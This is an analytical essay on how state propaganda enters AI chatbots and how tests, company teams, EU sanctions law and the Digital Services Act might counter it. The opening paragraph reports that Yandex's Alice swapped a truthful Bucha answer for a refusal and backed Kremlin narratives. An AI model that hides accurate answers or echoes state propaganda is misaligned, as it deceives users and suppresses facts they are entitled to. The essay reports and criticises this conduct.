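Censors can use the same mechanism. Centrum.cz reports that the researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi asked Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, seven questions about Russian disinformation. Alice supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian and refused to answer 86% of the time in English. When asked about the massacre in Bucha, it first produced a truthful answer, then replaced it with a refusal before the user saw anything.

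### Better sources and tests in small languages

The larger problem in a data void is the lack of reliable sources, which lists and labels for bad sources don't fix. Publishing a reliable article on an obscure subject gives the search an alternative to return. Researchers have seen more errors where reliable sources are scarce, and early work suggests that fact-checks improve models' answers.

Reporting costs far more than a filter, though, and a denial always comes after the false story. Publishers also limit the benefit of reporting when they block AI systems or charge for access. A newspaper could leave its fact-checks open and charge for everything else, which would cost it relatively little.

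In many countries, public money pays for reporting that the market won't support. *Russian Propaganda Infects AI Chatbots*, published by CEPA, a transatlantic think tank in Washington, regrets that the United States is cutting or eliminating its "information defenses", led by Voice of America and Radio Free Europe. Radio Free Asia, also US-funded, may supply much of the Uyghur-language news that doesn't come from the Chinese government. But CEPA is asking one government's media to correct another's, and a filter that excluded every state-controlled outlet might remove both.

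Developers also need to know where their products fail, and tests in English are not enough to find out. A journalist at the Estonian newspaper Postimees asked ChatGPT why Aivo Peterson, an Estonian whom prosecutors had charged with treason, was on trial. ChatGPT repeatedly referred him to TASS, according to Centrum.cz. Very few people outside Estonia would think to ask that question. Failures can also depend on the language of the question. In Samokhodskyi's test, the Chinese model DeepSeek was fully accurate in English and Ukrainian, but in Russian it used Kremlin terms in 29% of answers, calling the invasion a "special military operation". That is two answers out of seven, so a larger test is needed.

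Estonia now has a test of whether language models repeat Russian talking points. The Decoder reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language wrote the test's 75 questions in neutral, biased and manipulative versions and tested them in three languages. A small public institute can afford this because a language model scores the answers, from 1 for repeating Russian talking points to 5. Developers can train their models on any questions that become public, so the institute will have to keep writing new ones.

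### What the companies say they do

Companies describe their defences in general terms. Mistral told Euronews it continually invests in detecting and preventing disinformation. OpenAI said it has teams dedicated to disrupting covert influence operations, and a person familiar with Anthropic described a threat intelligence team with the same purpose. Google and xAI had not responded before Euronews published. In these statements, no company names a site it excludes or explains how its chatbot weighs state sources.

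Teams like these mainly catch people who misuse the company's own product, as OpenAI did when it banned the accounts promoting the Burke Institute. An operator who writes articles by hand, or with another company's model, has no account for the company to ban. The teams could help by reporting the websites they find to the engineers who run search and training, but it is unclear from the statements whether they do.

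In June and August 2026, RSF asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other banned outlets. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok produced full summaries with links and word-for-word excerpts. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that they sometimes did so after reading pages that stated the outlets were under sanctions. Only Meta AI refused throughout. OpenAI told RSF that it took the findings seriously and would look more closely at them.

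RSF takes Meta AI's refusals as proof that compliance is technically possible. The refusals prove that a company can block a request that names a banned outlet. Recognising the same outlet's article on an unfamiliar website is much harder, and RSF's requests didn't require it. The test also didn't measure how often people encounter banned outlets without asking for them.

### Do EU sanctions cover a chatbot's citations?

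Article 2f of EU Regulation 833/2014 forbids "operators" to broadcast content from listed Russian outlets or to help others broadcast it. The EU adopted this ban in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The European Commission's guidance on the ban, *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), interprets "broadcasting" as any way of distributing content to an audience, including online, and includes search engines among the services that must comply.

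The EU's highest court has also taken a broad view of the ban on broadcasting RT content. Three people in Germany face prosecution for posting RT videos on a free website that had raised 60,000 euros in donations, according to Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice interprets operator in Russia Reg 833 broadcast prohibition* (2026). On 2 July 2026 the court ruled that the ban applies whether or not the activity aims at a profit, according to its own *The prohibition on broadcasting content from the channel Russia Today* (2026). The extent and duration of the broadcasting don't matter either. An operator is anyone "directly or indirectly responsible" for making the content available to the public. Global Sanctions notes that the court disagreed with the Commission's earlier guidance, which the Commission then revised. A court could also depart from the guidance on chatbots.

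By this definition, a company whose chatbot reproduces long passages from RT is probably an operator. RUSI's *Defending Democracy* interprets the Commission's guidance to mean that a media outlet breaches the sanctions by republishing RT's content verbatim. Three of the chatbots in RSF's test came close to doing this.

Ordinary citations are a harder case. The Commission allows journalists and other operators to use extracts objectively to show the kind of information the banned outlets provide. A company could claim this exception if its chatbot quotes Sputnik and adds that no independent source confirms the story. Its claim would be weaker if the chatbot linked to Sputnik as if it were any other news site. If a model learned a story in training and retells it without a link, a prosecutor would find it very hard to show that the story came from RT.

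Maristany de las Casas asked the Commission in October 2025 to clarify how the sanctions apply to chatbots. The July 2026 edition of the guidance still doesn't mention chatbots, and as of December 2026 the courts do not appear to have ruled on the question. Meanwhile, chatbots send readers directly to the banned sites. Espreso (2026) reports Insight News Media's estimate that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked websites, including RT and Sputnik, in the last quarter of 2025. Those visits were only a fraction of the sites' traffic.

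Full compliance would still leave gaps. Switzerland has not adopted the media ban, and according to RUSI, the Swiss weekly Die Weltwoche published a translated RT article about Bucha in April 2025. A chatbot that cited the Swiss version would be citing an outlet that isn't on the list. The list also covers only media outlets, so it leaves out the Russian foreign ministry's website, one of the main sources in the answers about the Latvian election.

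### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

The EU's AI Act requires little that would help against this kind of manipulation. According to Centrum.cz, Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, requires companies to tell users that they are dealing with an AI and to mark synthetic content so that machines can recognise it. A chatbot that meets both requirements can still repeat an invented story. Centrum.cz adds that nobody is directly legally liable when an AI system spreads disinformation.

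Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, has proposed a legal duty to reduce what she calls careless speech. Companies would have to align their models with the truth and draw on varied and representative sources, instead of relying on how often a claim appears in the training data, which is the weakness that bulk publishing exploits. The duty would work best for checkable claims, such as the death of a named pilot. For Crimea's status, a regulator would have to decide which range of sources is representative.

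The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, comes closer to addressing the problem. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", because it can search the web and has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It was the first chatbot to receive this status, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties set out in the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce the risks its service creates for elections, public security and fundamental rights, among other things. It must also submit to independent audits and faces fines of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if it breaks the rules, according to Mondaq's *When A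 Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires OpenAI to look for risks and respond to them, but doesn't forbid slanted answers. OpenAI could respond with exclusion lists, labels or better testing. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that the risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. They point out that the act also names harm to media pluralism as a risk. This risk could count against a long exclusion list as well as careless citation.

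It is less clear whether the duties cover answers that ChatGPT gives without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to assess too. If the Commission disagrees, the act will cover propaganda that ChatGPT finds by searching, but perhaps not propaganda in the model's weights.

RSF wants the Commission to investigate whether OpenAI is neglecting its duty to prevent systemic disinformation risks, but the duties that come with the designation don't apply until January. The act may do more good by giving researchers access to companies' data. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group, is already using its rights under the act to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. With similar access to ChatGPT's data, researchers could count how often real users receive answers based on state media, instead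 of estimating it from survey figures and a few hundred test questions.

### Who draws up the lists

Several of these defences need a list of suspect sources, and officials and researchers want companies to share what they know. The EU official Chiara Zannini has called on AI companies to work together to detect LLM grooming, according to MLex's *Cooperate to detect ‘LLM grooming,’ EU official tells AI companies*. Maristany de las Casas proposes a shared, regularly updated repository of state sources. Sharing would spare each company from discovering the same network separately and would help small developers most, but it would also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly blocks a news site, readers can still find it through another company's chatbot, but an error in a shared list could remove the site from all of them.

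Governments have the strongest legal claim to draw up such a list. In a letter to members of the European Parliament, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas (2026), defended the sanctions procedure, pointing out that anyone listed can ask an independent court to annul the decision and that the Council, where the member states' governments decide, regularly reviews its measures. She also defended not warning people in advance, because they might move their assets out of reach. A news outlet can therefore contest a ban only after it has been imposed.

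The case against government lists is that governments are parties to the disputes. After the EU restricted eight more Russian media organisations, Moscow blocked 15 European ones, saying they "participate in spreading false information". Ukrinform's *Russia blocks 15 European media outlets in response to EU sanctions* adds that the Russian foreign ministry didn't say which outlets it had blocked. The two procedures aren't equivalent, because an EU listing comes with reasons and a right of appeal, but a developer who follows local law everywhere would have to apply both sets of restrictions.

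Critics can also point to the breadth of the EU's criteria. When the Council imposed sanctions on the Russian foundation Pravfond in April 2026, it said the foundation's legal and analytical work is "systematically used to reinforce key Kremlin disinformation points", as quoted in Reuters' *EU imposes sanctions on two Russian entities* (2026). That describes how others use the work, not whether it is accurate. In June, 25 members of the European Parliament called for sanctions on Xenia Fedorova, a commentator in French media, citing her links to a sanctioned Russian propagandist and her consistently "pro-Kremlin stance", according to Agence Europe's *25 MEPs call on EU to take action against commentator Xenia Fedorova* (2026). The links can be checked against evidence, but the stance is an opinion, and a chatbot that excluded people for their opinions would represent French debate poorly.

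Private raters can move faster than governments and don't have to take a side in a war. The Global Disinformation Index lists its principles as neutrality, independence and transparency, and says it works to "defund disinformation" (*Report March 2026*, 2026). But an outlet that objects to a private rating can't count on the kind of appeal Kallas describes, and the rater may earn money from the lists it recommends. Basic cases such as Al Jazeera are also open to dispute, and State Media Monitor changed its label for the US Agency for Global Media in 2025.

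Borrowed lists can have effects that their makers never considered. Latvia's media regulator decides which websites people in Latvia may reach, and Tilde used lists of that kind to choose training data for a model covering 34 languages. Tilde's model is open and comes with a paper that explains this choice, but outsiders can't inspect the choices that commercial developers make.

A chatbot without a blocklist would still favour some publishers over others, because search rankings already do, and state outlets gain whenever independent ones block crawlers. A developer could avoid some of the political argument by blocking only sites that deceive readers about who runs them, and by publishing the list with reasons and a way to appeal. Publishing it would show operators which of their domains no longer work, but they can find that out by asking the chatbot. The list would cover the Social Design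 Agency's Wikipedia clones but not RT or the Hanover Institute, which disclose who is behind them, so the developer would still have to rely on labels for those sources.
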